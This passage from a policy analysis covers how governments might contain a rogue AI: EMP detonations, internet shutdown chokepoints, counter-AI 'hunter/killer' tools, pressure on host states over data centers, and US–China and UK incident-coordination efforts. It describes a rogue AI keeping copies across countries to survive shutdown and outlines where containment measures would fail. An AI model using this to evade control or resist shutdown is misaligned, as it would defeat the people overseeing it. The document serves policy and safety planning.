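One way to attack a rogue AI's computing is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strong pulses over an area the size of the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, nobody can know without trying it how much equipment would fail, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's strength tenfold. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike.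 The pulses could also wreck the electrical grids that people would need to fight the AI.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to take control of the largest network providers, but most of them are probably based abroad. It could instead target the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these servers, nine of them American, but stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day. Physically disconnecting the internet would be difficult because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 existing or planned undersea cables, though disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. All these methods would severely harm ordinary life, and at best they would contain the AI without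 removing it.

The last option is to release other AI tools. "Digital vermin" would spread through computers and use up the resources the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but they are speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

The paper concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should coordinate before a crisis and try hard to prevent one. It adds that if authorities can identify specific targets, a measure like cutting power to a group of data centers would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. This is a reason to press the host state, since it is usually the one that can cut the power without a war.

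### Whether concentrated computing makes pressure easier

A state would probably be easier to press into acting against large data centers than against insurgents. Data centers cannot be moved across a border overnight. Brookings describes them as costly to conceal, and a fault in the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. They also need regular maintenance and chips from a handful of suppliers. A cabinet is less likely to split over a data center than Lebanon's was over the PLO, because a data center lacks the family ties in the army and sympathizers in parliament that an armed group can have.

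However, a rogue AI may need only a small part of one data center, while the rest serves people who have done nothing wrong. It can have copies in several countries, whereas an armed group that moves has to feed and house its fighters. Most of the computing is also in the states that are hardest to coerce. If the United States and China do have 90 percent of it, a large rogue system is more likely to be running in one of them than in a small state that others could pressure. A small country might then be trying to get Washington to act.

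Because computing is concentrated at large sites, limiting what a rogue AI can do should be easier than getting rid of it. Only a few governments and companies would have to cooperate to deny it those sites, and most of them would have their own reasons to help. Getting rid of it would mean finding the last small copy, which would take cooperation from nearly everyone.

### The US–China incident channel and the Manchester Compact

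Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

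A near miss may have encouraged the two governments. According to Huxiu, CNN reported that in the spring an AI tool wrongly flagged a Chinese cargo ship to American analysts as carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Troops were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the finding. CNN published the story two days before the New York talks, but neither government has linked the incident to the talks.

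The channel seems to have remained mostly a plan. In September, Huxiu reported disagreement over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and said China opposed letting one side define it alone. On 11 November Bessent said the coming talks in Shenzhen would create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents and include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. AsiaOne reported that Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting covered human involvement in military decisions and limits on chips, but the account did not mention a working channel.

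Even a basic channel between governments would help if the host state didn't know about the AI system, because the other government could privately send it evidence and give it a chance to act before anyone made threats. The channel would help much less if the host wanted to keep the system. Leaving chip controls out of the talks also made sense, since China would have less reason to report an incident if it expected to lose chips for doing so.

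Britain's proposal is broader and less advanced. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

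The guardrails mostly concern developers' conduct. As announced, they do not specify what a government should do about a rogue AI on its territory, give foreign inspectors a right to enter a data center, or set a penalty for refusing. Reporting and outside checks would still help a host discover a problem early, when shutting the system down is least disruptive. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, writes that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.
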